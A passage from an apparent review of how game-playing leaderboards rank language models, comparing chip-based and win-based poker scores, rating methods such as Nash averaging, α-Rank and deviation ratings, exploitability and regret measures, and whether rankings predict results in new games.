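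The pairing with GPT-5 mini was probably the most important of those. GPT-5 mini accounted for 68% of all the chips that losing models lost, and Grok 4 won 90% of their matches, the most one-sided result in the tournament. As a rough estimate, if the total over 100 hands has a standard deviation of 130 big blinds, as it would for the simple no-limit program in the AIVAT tests, a 90% chance of finishing ahead corresponds to a mean of 1.28 × 130, or about 167 bb/100. Averaged over nine opponents, that adds 18.5 bb/100 to Grok 4's score, about two-thirds of its total. Against the other eight models, it would have averaged only about 10 bb/100.

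GPT-5 mini came last on chips by a long way, but it won 55% of its matches against Gemini 3 Flash and 65% against Gemini 3 Pro. With 200 episodes per pairing, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the 55% could be luck, but the 65% almost certainly isn't. The models' playing styles may explain these results. GPT-5 mini raised 98% of the hands in which it acted first, and Gemini 3 Pro folded 44% of its big blinds to such raises. At those rates, GPT-5 mini would win about 21 small pots per 100 hands uncontested. A player can win many 100-hand matches this way and still lose heavily on average against opponents who fold less often.

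Google also held a three-day knockout for the eight highest-ranked poker models. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced that the final would be on the day the full leaderboard was released. In a knockout, the winner of each match advances regardless of the margin, and one unlucky match can eliminate the best player. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues treat the bracket as an event for the public and base their analysis on the full set of pairings.

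By November, the platform had switched its poker ranking from chips to wins. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaderboard that combines ten games. Poker is scored in big blinds and chess in wins and draws, which have no common scale, so the paper reduces each episode to a win, a draw or a loss and fits a Bradley-Terry model.

The poker data cover 28 models and 29,932 episodes, or about 3 million hands, up to 8 October. GPT-6 Astra leads the poker ranking but is fourth on the combined leaderboard, which gives every game equal weight and has Gemini 4 Carbon in first place. Both the scoring rule and the models have changed since February, so comparing this poker ranking with February's would mix the effect of the new rule with the effect of new opponents.

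If the prompt still tells models to maximise expected value, the objection to GENSTRAT's win ranking now applies to Game Arena too. It applies less strongly because folding one bad hand doesn't lose a 100-hand episode, and a player who makes more chips per hand will usually win more episodes. The difference between the two goals matters most near the end of an episode, when a model playing for wins, unlike one maximising expected value, would take the score into account.

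The new scheduling system also makes it harder to recover a fair chip ranking. To save money, the platform plays fewer episodes between two models once it is clear which is better. Across the ten games, pairs of nearly equal strength used 95.6% of their maximum number of episodes, while very uneven pairs used 15.5%. A strong model therefore plays most of its hands against other strong models. An analyst calculating bb/100 from these data should calculate it for each pair first and then average over the pairs, because a plain average over hands would give too little weight to results against weak models.

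Scoring by wins has a more serious effect in Bargaining, another of the ten games. Bargaining is a general-sum game in which two models negotiate over items whose value to each side is private. Both gain if they agree, and both get nothing if they don't. The combined leaderboard, however, records only a win, a draw or a loss. A deal worth 6 to one model and 8 to the other would presumably count as a loss for the first. If a failed negotiation counts as a draw, that model gets a better rating by refusing the deal, even though refusing leaves both sides worse off.

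### The other poker leaderboards

The GTO Wizard Benchmark measures expected payoff against a single opponent rather than a field. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play, and used AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck on the results. Every model lost. The best, GPT-5.3 with its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, while GPT-4 lost 136. According to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, which ranks agents by the same luck-adjusted measure, no language model has won yet.

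Ranking by matches won would not separate the models here. All of them lost on luck-adjusted chips, so GPT-5.3 would tie for last place with a test program that goes all-in on every hand and loses 381 bb/100. Expected payoff shows how far apart they are, although the top places are close. GPT-5.3 leads GPT-5.4 by 1.8 bb/100, well within the published error of about 3 to 4 bb/100 on each score.

Two leaderboards that both rank by chips can also disagree. Three models appear in both the February Game Arena tournament and the GTO Wizard results.

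| Model | Against nine other language models (bb/100) | Against GTO Wizard AI (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | −22.3 ± 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −30.1 ± 7.5 |

Grok 4 is first of the three in one list and last in the other, where it did about as well as a program that always folds (−64.6). Its loose, aggressive style may have won large pots from weaker models and lost them to an opponent that makes few mistakes. But the GTO Wizard matches also had stacks twice as deep and treated each hand separately, so the models couldn't learn from earlier hands. The gap between Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the second column is also only about twice its error.

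Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) is meant to measure which model can make the most money at poker, but its scoring rule doesn't quite do that. Ten models sit at one table for 100 hands, starting with 100 big blinds each. Chips carry over between hands, and models can't buy more. Vals AI ranks the models in each game by their final chips and, for those that went broke, by the order in which they went out. It then feeds these places into TrueSkill, a rating system developed at Microsoft. TrueSkill represents each player's skill as a normal distribution and updates its mean and spread after every game.

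The rating uses only the finishing order, so it rewards survival. At a ten-player table, someone who folded every hand would post both blinds ten times in 100 hands and lose 15 big blinds, or somewhat more as other players dropped out, but would still finish above everyone who went broke. Among the 17 models, GPT-5.2 came first after 20,000 hands, and Gemini 3 Flash came third with a tight, cautious style. Gemini 3 Flash was only sixth of ten by chips in Game Arena, although cautious play is also a greater disadvantage in the heads-up format used there.

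Vals AI had practical reasons to limit the influence of single hands. When different models played the same pair of aces from the same seat, their results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467. A few hands like that can decide a chip total over 100 hands, but they can change a player's rank in one game by at most nine places.

| Leaderboard | Unit | Measure | Amount of play | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
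| GENSTRAT | One deal, played from both seats | Chip margin, adjusted for opponents | 40,412 matches | GPT-6 Astra |
| Game Arena, February 2026 | Hand | bb/100 | 900,000 hands | GPT-5.2 |
| Game Arena, November 2026 | 100-hand episode | Wins, with draws as half | About 3 million hands | GPT-6 Astra |
| GTO Wizard Benchmark | Hand | Luck-adjusted bb/100 | 5,000 hands per model | GPT-5.3 |
| Vals AI | 100-hand game with ten players | Finishing order | 20,000 hands | GPT-5.2 |

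GPT models lead all five lists, but the entrants and dates differ too much for this to show that the scoring rule is unimportant. Game Arena's February results are the best poker evidence in the table, because both measures come from the same matches. In those results, the scoring rule made no difference to the first two places but a large difference to the third.

Luck matters more in smaller events. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that PokerBattle.ai, an online cash-game tournament for nine language models, had about 3,800 hands per model. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the 95% interval after 3,800 hands is about ±41 bb/100, wide enough to cover the gap between first and sixth place in Game Arena.

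*Poker Arena* (2026) ranks seven models by chips and by an average of several measures of playing skill. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.571, which isn't statistically significant with so few models. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fifth on the skill measures but first by chips, a difference the researchers attribute to luck in the cards. This four-place difference accounts for 16 of the 24 points in the sum of squared rank differences.

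*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often each of six models won a hand, how often it won the hands it chose to enter, and how many chips it gained in an average winning hand. The paper uses these figures to describe styles of play, not to rank skill. Calculating expected payoff from them would also require the average size of a loss.

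## Rating methods that reweight opponents, and scores set against optimal play

Tartanian2 won the 2008 no-limit poker event by total bankroll because of its results against one weak program. Some rating methods reduce the influence of the field by calculating how much each opponent should count, so the organiser doesn't have to decide. Another way is to compare an agent's play with optimal play.

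### Nash averaging

Extra copies of one agent can distort a rating. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give an example in which A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. If ten copies of B take part, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time, because A and C play most of their games against B, and those results are much closer to even.

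Total bankroll has the same weakness. Suppose the University of Alberta had entered three extra copies of Hyperborean in 2008. Copies break even against each other, so Hyperborean's total would stay at 2.86 small bets per hand. But Tartanian2 would lose 0.625 to each copy and BluffBot 0.109, which would cut their totals to 2.26 and 2.74 and put Hyperborean in the lead.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging to remove this effect. The method takes a table of results between every pair of agents, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. The paper used the log-odds of winning, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of games won, but average chips won also fit this format.

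The method treats the table as a new zero-sum game in which two players each choose an agent and receive the result that the table gives for that pair. An equilibrium strategy in this game is a set of weights on the agents, chosen so that no agent beats the weighted mix on average. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly. An agent's rating is its average result against the mix:

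rating of *i* = Σ *p*ⱼ*a*ᵢⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ is the weight on agent *j* and *a*ᵢⱼ is the result of *i* against *j*. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding copies never changes a rating, because the copies share the weight of the original.

In the 2008 no-limit event, Hyperborean beat every rival. Any mix that includes another program would lose to it, so Hyperborean gets all the weight, and each program's rating is its result against Hyperborean. In chips, the ratings are 0 for Hyperborean, −0.109 for BluffBot, −0.625 for Tartanian2 and −2.130 for Ballarat, the same order as in the instant runoff. If the table instead records +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, Hyperborean is first with 0 and the other three tie on −1.

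### Choosing between chips and wins still comes first

When no agent beats all the others, the choice of input can change which one ranks first. In this invented example, the first four columns of results give chips per hand.

| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Weight, chips | Rating, chips | Weight, wins | Rating, wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
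| B | −1 | – | +1 | +1 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| C | +1 | −1 | – | −6 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −1 | +6 | – | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

If each result counts only as a win or a loss, A, B and C form a cycle and share the weight equally. D loses to two of them and beats one, so its rating is (−1 − 1 + 1)/3 = −0.33.

In chips, D would beat that equal mix by (−1 − 1 + 6)/3 = 1.33, so the mix is no longer an equilibrium. The weight moves to A, C and D, mostly to A, and B's rating becomes

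0.75 × (−1) + 0.125 × 1 + 0.125 × 1 = −0.50.

B shares first place on wins and comes last on chips, while D does the opposite. Nash averaging calculates the opponents' weights, but the organiser still has to decide whether the table records wins or chips.

The example also shows that a rating method unaffected by duplicate agents can still depend on which agents enter. Without D, the other three agents tie on either input. Adding D, which is not a copy of any of them, puts B last on chips.

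Ratings can also jump when a close result is reversed. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B by 1.5, B beats C by 1.5, and C beats A by a tiny margin, so all three have a rating of 0. If A narrowly beats C instead, all the weight goes to A and B's rating drops to −1.5. In poker, a little luck could decide a match that close.

Nash averaging also needs a result for every pair of models. In the GENSTRAT tournament of Shadarevian and colleagues, only 47 of the 66 pairs played each other, so an analyst would have to estimate the 19 missing results before applying it.

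### α-Rank, voting and deviation ratings

Nash averaging is limited to two-player zero-sum games. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for general-sum games with any number of players. Its input is a table of each player's payoff for every assignment of agents to seats.

α-Rank imagines a population for each seat, with every member using the same agent. Occasionally a member switches to another agent, and the new agent may spread through its population if it earns more against the agents in the other seats. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, give the probability of moving to a combination that changes the seat's payoff by Δ as

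η(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−α*m*Δ)).

Here *m* is the population size, η is 1 divided by the number of possible switches, and α sets how strongly higher payoffs are favoured. A combination's score is the share of time the populations spend in it over the long run. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) describes this score as the combination's resistance to "invasion" by other strategies.

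When α is very large, a new agent that earns more always takes over and one that earns less almost never does. Only the order of the payoffs then matters, so doubling the stakes has no effect. But the order can differ depending on whether payoffs are measured in chips or wins. Against Ballarat, Tartanian2 has the highest payoff in chips but ties with BluffBot and Hyperborean in wins. This doesn't change first place in the 2008 table, because the populations end up using Hyperborean in both seats with either measure.

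α-Rank guarantees a unique ranking, and the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of combinations. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game, by contrast, is intractable in general.

Lanctot, Larson and their co-authors borrow from elections instead. They treat each game or task as a voter that ranks the agents, and the rankings are the only input. Their preferred method, maximal lotteries, starts from the vote margin

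M(*x*, *y*) = votes placing *x* above *y* − votes placing *y* above *x*.

It then finds the equilibrium weights for the table of margins, as Nash averaging does for a table of payoffs. The agents with positive weight rank first. To rank the rest, Lanctot and colleagues remove those agents and repeat the calculation.

Under maximal lotteries, an agent that wins a majority against every other agent comes first, and adding copies of an agent doesn't affect the result. If two separate sets of games agree on a winner, combining them gives the same winner. The method suits a leaderboard that combines poker and chess, whose scores have no common unit. However, as Marris and colleagues point out, a ranking discards the size of each win.

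Their own method, deviation ratings, keeps payoff sizes and also works for general-sum games with any number of players. It starts from a probability distribution σ over combinations of agents. The rating of agent *a* in a given seat is the average change in that seat's payoff if *a* always played there, whichever agent the distribution had selected:

*r*(*a*) = Σ σ(*s*)[*G*(*a*, others in *s*) − *G*(*s*)].

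*G* is the seat's payoff, and the sum covers every combination *s*. A linear program finds the σ that minimizes the largest of these changes. The algorithm fixes the ratings of the agents that reach this maximum, then repeats the step for the others. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings are unique, never exceed zero and don't change when someone adds a copy of an agent. For the 2008 chip table, they equal the Nash averages.

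| Method | Games it covers | Unaffected by copies | Uses the size of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash averaging | Two-player zero-sum | Yes | Yes |
| α-Rank | Any | No guarantee | Only their order, if α is very large |
| Maximal lotteries | Any that rank the players | Yes | No |
| Deviation ratings | Any | Yes | Yes |

### How these methods changed real rankings

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 agents and 54 Atari video games. The method sets up a contest in which one side chooses agents and the other chooses the Atari games that are hardest for them. Human players tied for first with the best programs of the time. The researchers concluded that programs had appeared better than humans because the collection contained too many games that suited programs.

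Lanctot and colleagues found that such results can depend heavily on which players are included. With eight programs, Nash averaging put all its weight on four of the 54 games, and four programs tied for first. When they added human players and a random player, the weight again fell on four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. Human players joined the tie for first, and one of the programs dropped out of it.

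Voting gave steadier rankings. All nine voting methods that Lanctot and colleagues tried put the program Rainbow first, and only A3C changed position relative to the other programs. A3C came second when they counted first places and fifth under the Borda count, which gives points for every place, because it was the best on many games but did worse on others.

They also compared the methods on AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models. GPT-4 came first under every voting method, but Nash averaging tied it with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 wasn't first.

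Lanctot and colleagues tested how well each method predicts results in Diplomacy, a seven-player game, using 31,049 online games between 52,958 people. They ranked the players from 28,049 of these games, then counted how many of the 21 pairs of players in each remaining game finished in the opposite order to the ranking. They repeated this for 50 random splits of the games. Copeland's method, which counts how many rivals a player beats in pairwise comparisons, made the fewest errors. It and two versions of approval voting, which count finishes in the top two or top three, did significantly better than Elo, while the Borda count did significantly worse.

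The organisers of the data still had to choose a measure first. They ranked players by the number of supply centres (the territories that decide the game) each held at the end, although the aim is to be the first to control 18. A ranking based only on outright victories would treat all the losers alike. Nash averaging and α-Rank weren't practical, because a table of every combination of seven players would need more than 10^32 entries.

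Ratings can also influence which agents developers build. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated a leaderboard on which each new model had to achieve the highest rating so far. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in the skills the test questions covered most. Under the paper's equilibrium-based ratings, which are unaffected by duplicate questions, the models kept a broader range of skills. A poker leaderboard with many reckless opponents could similarly encourage developers to build agents that specialise in beating them.

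### Ranking agents that are almost equal

No weighting can make up for uncertain results. Rowland and colleagues tested α-Rank on simulated football and on a very small poker game, three-player Kuhn poker, with random noise in the outcomes. The poker rankings varied much more between runs than the football rankings. They suspect this is because more of the payoff differences in poker were close to zero, so a little noise could change which of two agents appeared better.

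They also derive how many games guarantee the correct α-Rank order when α is very large. If payoffs lie between −*M* and *M*, and the smallest payoff gap is Δ, then each combination needs more than

*N* = 8(*M*/Δ)² ln(2*SK*/δ) games,

where *S* is the number of combinations, *K* is the number of players and δ is the accepted chance of an error. The leading programs in the 2016 no-limit poker event could win or lose 200 big blinds in a hand, and the winner beat Slumbot by 0.012 per hand. For three programs and a 5% chance of error, a gap that small requires about 15 billion hands per combination. The bound is very cautious, because it uses only the largest possible payoff and not the usual spread.

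### How exploitable the winning poker programs were

Exploitability doesn't depend on which other agents entered, because it measures an agent's result against the best possible opponent. To calculate it exactly, researchers need the agent's probability of taking each action with every possible hand. They use these probabilities to find how likely the agent is to hold each hand after any sequence of bets. They then work backwards from the end of the game, choosing the opponent's best action wherever the opponent acts and averaging over the possibilities wherever the agent acts or the dealer turns a card.

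A program that always calls makes a simple example. With stacks of 200 big blinds, its best opponent waits for all the cards and then bets everything whenever it is more likely than not to win. It bets on half the hands and wins three-quarters of those bets, so it gains

0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand.

Limit hold'em has about 10^14 decision points, and by 2011 Johanson and colleagues could measure exploitability in that game. The no-limit game in the program competition has more than 10^160, far too many for the same calculation, so Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling estimated a lower bound on exploitability in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*.

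The local best response method plays actual hands against a program whose strategy it can consult. After each action by the program, it updates the probabilities of the 1,326 two-card hands the program could hold. It then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming that if the program doesn't fold at once, both players will check or call for the rest of the hand. This is a legal way to play, so its average winnings can't exceed the program's true exploitability, but they can fall well short of it. For example, against a program that always calls, the method won 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet in any round and 49 when it could bet only in the last two.

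Lisý and Bowling tested Hyperborean's 2013 and 2014 versions and the programs that came second and third in 2016. Each could lose several big blinds per hand, more than the 0.75 that a player loses by always folding. Yet the top three programs of 2016 had finished less than 0.024 big blinds per hand apart in their matches. The programs had solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands, and this grouping caused more of the exploitability than the limited choice of bet sizes did.

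These weaknesses hadn't shown up in the tournament results because no entrant was designed to find them. But exploitability alone is a poor ranking rule, since it would place a program that always folds above all of these programs.

### Language models against equilibrium play

Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of GENSTRAT's 50 games, 26 exactly and one with negligible error. Ten language models then played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategies, taking both seats on the same deals. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.28. The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.32.

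A model that breaks even can still be exploitable, like a player who always throws rock in rock-paper-scissors, but it rarely makes a move that loses value against equilibrium play. To measure such mistakes directly, the researchers calculated the regret of 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 games. Regret is the number of chips an action gives up compared with the best action, if both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal.

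Frontier models chose a zero-regret action 98% of the time in the easiest third of the games and 93% in the hardest third. The weakest models fell from 89% to 69%. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions and stayed above 98% at every level of difficulty. However, most of the hardest games were too large to solve, and the models differ most on those games.

The models were also predictable. Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times at points where equilibrium play randomises, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these points. An opponent who knew the models' habits there could gain 0.02 chips per deal from GPT-6 Astra, about 0.06 from the top models on average and 0.13 from the weakest, if the models played the equilibrium everywhere else. The weakest models therefore lose far more through ordinary mistakes than through predictability.

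### Scoring every decision

*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, November 2026) applies a similar idea to three small language models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five games, including Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice, against four kinds of opponent. At each decision, the researchers recorded the model's action and separately asked it what it believed about the opponent's hidden cards or position.

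The models' actions often didn't depend on the situation. The researchers could assess the model's responses in 46 combinations of model, game and opponent, and equilibrium play varied with the situation in 38 of them. In 10 of those 38, the model always chose the same action when it had the same options. This was partly because the models had to give their most likely answer every time. When the researchers allowed a little randomness, the number of combinations with such fixed play fell from 16 to 5 across all 46.

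The models' stated beliefs were also poor. On average, a model would have needed to move 25% to 29% of its probability to match the correct belief against an equilibrium opponent. Never updating the initial belief would have given a smaller error of 17% to 23%. The models' actions were best responses to their own stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random choices. But the belief prompt described the opponent as unexploitable and the action prompt didn't, which may explain some of the mismatch between beliefs and actions.

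A win rate wouldn't reveal any of this, since a model can win a hand after a bad decision. But Kingston and colleagues acknowledge that measuring distance from one equilibrium strategy penalises actions that are just as good and gives no credit for exploiting a weak opponent. Regret doesn't penalise equally good actions. When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose differently in GENSTRAT's solved games, both choices were optimal 83% of the time.

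### Winning more from weak opponents

Regret against equilibrium play still doesn't reward a player for exploiting an opponent's mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's losing bluffs against Llama would have zero regret, because bluffing and not bluffing with the card it held have the same expected payoff at equilibrium.

One remedy is to compare an agent with the best response to its actual opponent. Shadarevian and colleagues did this using simple game-playing programs, written by three of the language models, as opponents. For five games, they calculated the best and worst possible responses to each program and scored the models on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). When the prompt included the program's strategy, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.98 and 1.02 (sampling error can push a score slightly above 1). When the strategy was hidden, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet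 4.6 scored 0.71, while Llama scored 0.53 in both conditions.

The stronger models could thus exploit a weak opponent almost perfectly if they knew how it played, but earned less if they didn't. An organiser who cares about both safety and exploitation can report exploitability alongside expected payoff against a stated set of opponents. Combining them into one score, as the rock-paper-scissors benchmark does, again requires deciding how much each should count.

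Each GENSTRAT match was a single deal, so a model had almost no chance to learn an opponent's hidden strategy by watching it play. Measuring how well models can do this would require repeated deals against the same opponent.

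## Which scores support a claim of general strategic ability

If we call the top model on a leaderboard a strong strategist in general, we assume that the leaderboard combines results from different games sensibly and that its ranking would hold in games the models haven't played.

### Putting different games on one scale

Chips in one game and points in another have no common unit, so an organiser can't average them directly. Suppose agents P and Q play three games against each other, and the payoffs in each game are roughly normally distributed.

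| Game | P's mean payoff | Standard deviation | P's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small card game | +0.5 | 1 | 69% |
| Dice game | +0.4 | 1 | 66% |
| High-stakes poker | −6 | 100 | 48% |

P's raw average is (0.5 + 0.4 − 6)/3 = −1.7, so Q ranks first, although P is clearly better at two games and the third is almost even. Nearly all the noise also comes from the poker game. After 1,000 rounds of each game, the raw average has a standard error of about 1.05, so Q's lead isn't statistically significant. If the organiser divides each payoff by the game's standard deviation, P's average is +0.28, with a standard error of 0.02. P's average win rate is 61%.

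Win rates can be averaged across games with different payoff units, but the average can hide heavy losses in one game. Suppose agent R plays Q at two games. In a board game, the loser pays the winner 1 point, and R wins 55% of the time. In a betting game, R wins 2 chips in 70% of deals and loses 12 in the rest. R's average win rate is 62.5%, but it loses an average of 2.2 chips per deal in the betting game. Dividing R's mean payoff in each game by the standard deviation of its payoffs gives +0.10 and −0.34, which average −0.12.

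The organiser must use one standard deviation per game for all agents, because dividing each agent's payoff by that agent's own standard deviation would reward steady play, as counting wins in long matches does. The choice of standard deviation also affects the results. Shadarevian and colleagues compared the gap between the best and worst models on GENSTRAT's eight hardest games with the gap on all 50. The gap on the hardest games was 1.7 times as large when measured in chips, 1.35 times as large when divided by the standard deviation of payoffs under random play, and 1.12 times as large when divided by the spread of the tournament's own results. Random players may also bet everything on hands that competent players would fold. This would inflate the standard deviation, and dividing by it would make differences between competent players look small.

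Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBench*, use a different score for ten games that include Kuhn poker, Pig and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If S₁ and S₂ are the two players' total scores over all their matches, then

relative advantage = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₁ + S₂).

In zero-sum games, a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, so the relative advantage is the share of matches won minus the share lost. The size of the pots in Kuhn poker therefore has no effect. The formula wouldn't work with chip winnings, because the two players' winnings add up to zero.

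In general-sum games, S₁ and S₂ are the rewards each player earned. In the earlier example of 200 turns against tit-for-tat, the player who always defects wins 204–199, a relative advantage of 5/403, or 0.012. The player who defects only on the last turn wins 602–597, a relative advantage of 5/1,199, or 0.004, which is about a third of the constant defector's score despite the far higher reward.

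Luck also affects how relative advantages compare across games. Duan and colleagues found that the language models of the time almost always lost to a simple search program in games without chance or hidden information, but were competitive in games with either. The score may explain part of this difference, because luck pulls both players' win rates towards one half. Each pairing also had only 50 matches, so the standard error of a relative advantage can be as large as 0.14.

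*GameBench* (2024) rates its agents with a Bradley-Terry model fitted to wins and losses. The agents are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with and without prompting methods meant to improve their reasoning, a human player, and an agent that moves at random. A rating alone shows only that one model is stronger than another, but comparing the models with the human and random players gives some idea of whether any of them is strong.

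The table applies these scores to the two invented examples.

| Score | P against Q | R against Q |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average payoff | −1.7 | −1.05 |
| Payoff divided by standard deviation | +0.28 | −0.12 |
| Win rate | 61% | 62.5% |
| Relative advantage (wins minus losses) | +0.22 | +0.25 |
| Bradley-Terry strength difference | +0.44 | +0.51 |

Only payoff divided by its standard deviation puts P ahead and R behind. The last three scores are all versions of win rate here, so none of them reflects the size of R's losses.

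Another remedy is to have every model play the same trained opponent. Shadarevian and colleagues describe gg-bench, a 2025 benchmark that uses games written by a language model. It scores each model by its win rate against an agent trained by playing itself. The score then depends on how well the agent learned each game, but not on which other models enter. Games where the agent is so strong that every model loses, or so weak that every model wins, can't affect the ranking, so it depends on the games where the agent is of middling strength.

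DuelLab's *Methodology* describes a suite in which models write programs to play private games, mostly without hidden information. DuelLab calculates an Elo rating for each game, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, converts the result to a score from 0 to 100 relative to the other entrants, and averages the scores over games. Such a scale can be sensitive to one weak entrant. Suppose the weakest program gets 0 and the strongest gets 100. Programs rated 1500, 1600 and 1700 would then score 0, 50 and 100. If a program rated 500 joined, the original three would score 83, 92 and 100, and that game would count for much less in comparing them.

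### A leader that comes last at one game

Game Arena's combined leaderboard weights its ten games equally, but some games affect the ranking more than others. When Plomecka and colleagues rate the models on each game separately, the ratings span 1,648 points in chess but only 317 in Bargaining, where results are less one-sided.

A combined rating can also be a poor guide to a particular game. Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest combined rating, comes first in six of the nine games it has played and second in two more. In Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game in which players complete squares, it comes last of 39 models. Its combined rating is 68 points above Claude Fable 5.2's, which predicts that it will win 60% of their games. In Dots and Boxes, its rating is 907 points below Claude Fable 5.2's, which predicts that it will win about 0.5%.

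Plomecka and colleagues also publish skill profiles. Fifteen AI researchers rated the games they knew on how much each requires six abilities, and a model's score for an ability is the average of its results weighted by those ratings. Gemini 4 Carbon failed at Dots and Boxes, which was rated 4 out of 5 for planning. It is still at the upper end of all six scales, including planning, because its results in the other games that require planning outweigh that failure.

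The profiles are more informative for models with similar combined ratings. In the leaderboard's first release, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. In their direct matches at four board games, Opus 5 won 54 and Sol won 13. But Sol won all eight of their chess games, won the poker matches 118–82 and won eight of the ten negotiations that weren't drawn.

Changing how the games are combined makes little difference to the overall order. Plomecka and colleagues tried six alternatives, including averages of win rates and of ranks. The resulting rankings all correlated at 0.986 or higher with the main one, and no model moved more than five places. However, all six alternatives use the same wins, draws and losses, so the comparison doesn't test whether scoring by payoffs or margins would change the order.

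### Does the chip ranking predict results in new games?

A ranking is better evidence of general ability if it predicts results that were not used to produce it. Shadarevian and colleagues tested GENSTRAT's chip ranking on three sets of new games, each less similar to the original 50 than the one before.

The first set was ten new betting games from the same generator. The researchers fixed their predictions before ten models played 440 matches. Predicted and observed strengths had a rank correlation of 0.96. Claude Fable 5.1 moved from fifth to third, two other models each dropped one place, and the rest kept their positions.

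The second set was ten card games without betting, in which players draft cards, play them for their effects or move simultaneously. The ranking of the ten models on these games had a correlation of 0.83 with the original ranking, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from fourth to seventh.

The third set had six games from outside the betting-game generator: three card games, a board game with hidden pieces, a market in which firms compete over several rounds, and a contract negotiation. The correlations for single games ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. When the researchers divided the strengths in each game by that game's payoff spread under random play, then averaged them across games, the correlation rose to 0.95, so the average was a better test of the ranking than any single game.

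These correlations partly reflect the large gap between strong and weak models. If the five stronger models always ranked above the five weaker ones, but the order within each group was random, the correlation would still average 0.76. The correlation of 0.96 therefore shows that the ranking also predicts much of the order within each group, while 0.83 is only slightly higher than the grouping alone would produce.

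Another possibility is that the ranking measures general capability and has little to do with strategy. Shadarevian and colleagues checked this with LMArena's text leaderboard, which ranks chatbots by people's preferences between their answers. It correlates at 0.72 with strength in the six new games. The published scores correlate at 0.84 with the new betting games and 0.75 with the games without betting. A ranking unrelated to games therefore predicts some of the results quite well.

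A partial correlation estimates how closely two rankings agree after allowing for a third. The GENSTRAT ranking also has a correlation of 0.72 with LMArena's among these ten models, so the calculation is

(0.95 − 0.72 × 0.72) / √((1 − 0.72²)(1 − 0.72²)) ≈ 0.90.

GENSTRAT therefore adds a great deal to what LMArena predicts. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00, because there are only ten models. The researchers made this calculation after seeing the results. The test they had fixed in advance used three of the six games and gave 0.98, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.00.

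The ratings also predicted results against opponents that weren't language models. In matches against written strategy programs, a model rated one chip higher won about 1.1 chips more per match when it could read the program's strategy, and about 0.9 more when it couldn't. The second estimate is much less certain, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.58.

This strongly supports the claim about the leader. GPT-6 Astra, first on the original games, was first on both sets of ten and on four of the six further games, and second on the other two. A single rank is less informative for lower-ranked models. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game but eighth of ten in one of the card games. Across the original 50 games, the variation in how models did on particular games was about a third as large as the variation in their overall strength. Without Llama, the weakest model, it was about two-thirds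 as large, although that estimate is uncertain.

A suite with few games also ranks models less reliably. When Shadarevian and colleagues recalculated the ranking from random sets of five games, the median correlation with the full ranking was 0.89, but in the worst 5% of draws it was 0.68 or lower. All the evidence comes from two-player games, with each deal or negotiation scored separately, so it doesn't cover teamwork, games with more players, or learning about an opponent over many deals.

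Shadarevian and colleagues put only the chip ranking to these tests. They report no such results for a ranking by wins, and they measured success in the new games by payoffs too. Still, the published numbers limit how well a win ranking could have done. The win and chip rankings had a correlation of 0.77, and the chip ranking had one of 0.96 with results in the fresh betting games. If both figures applied to the same models, the correlation between the win ranking and those results would have to lie within

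0.77 × 0.96 ± √((1 − 0.77²)(1 − 0.96²)),

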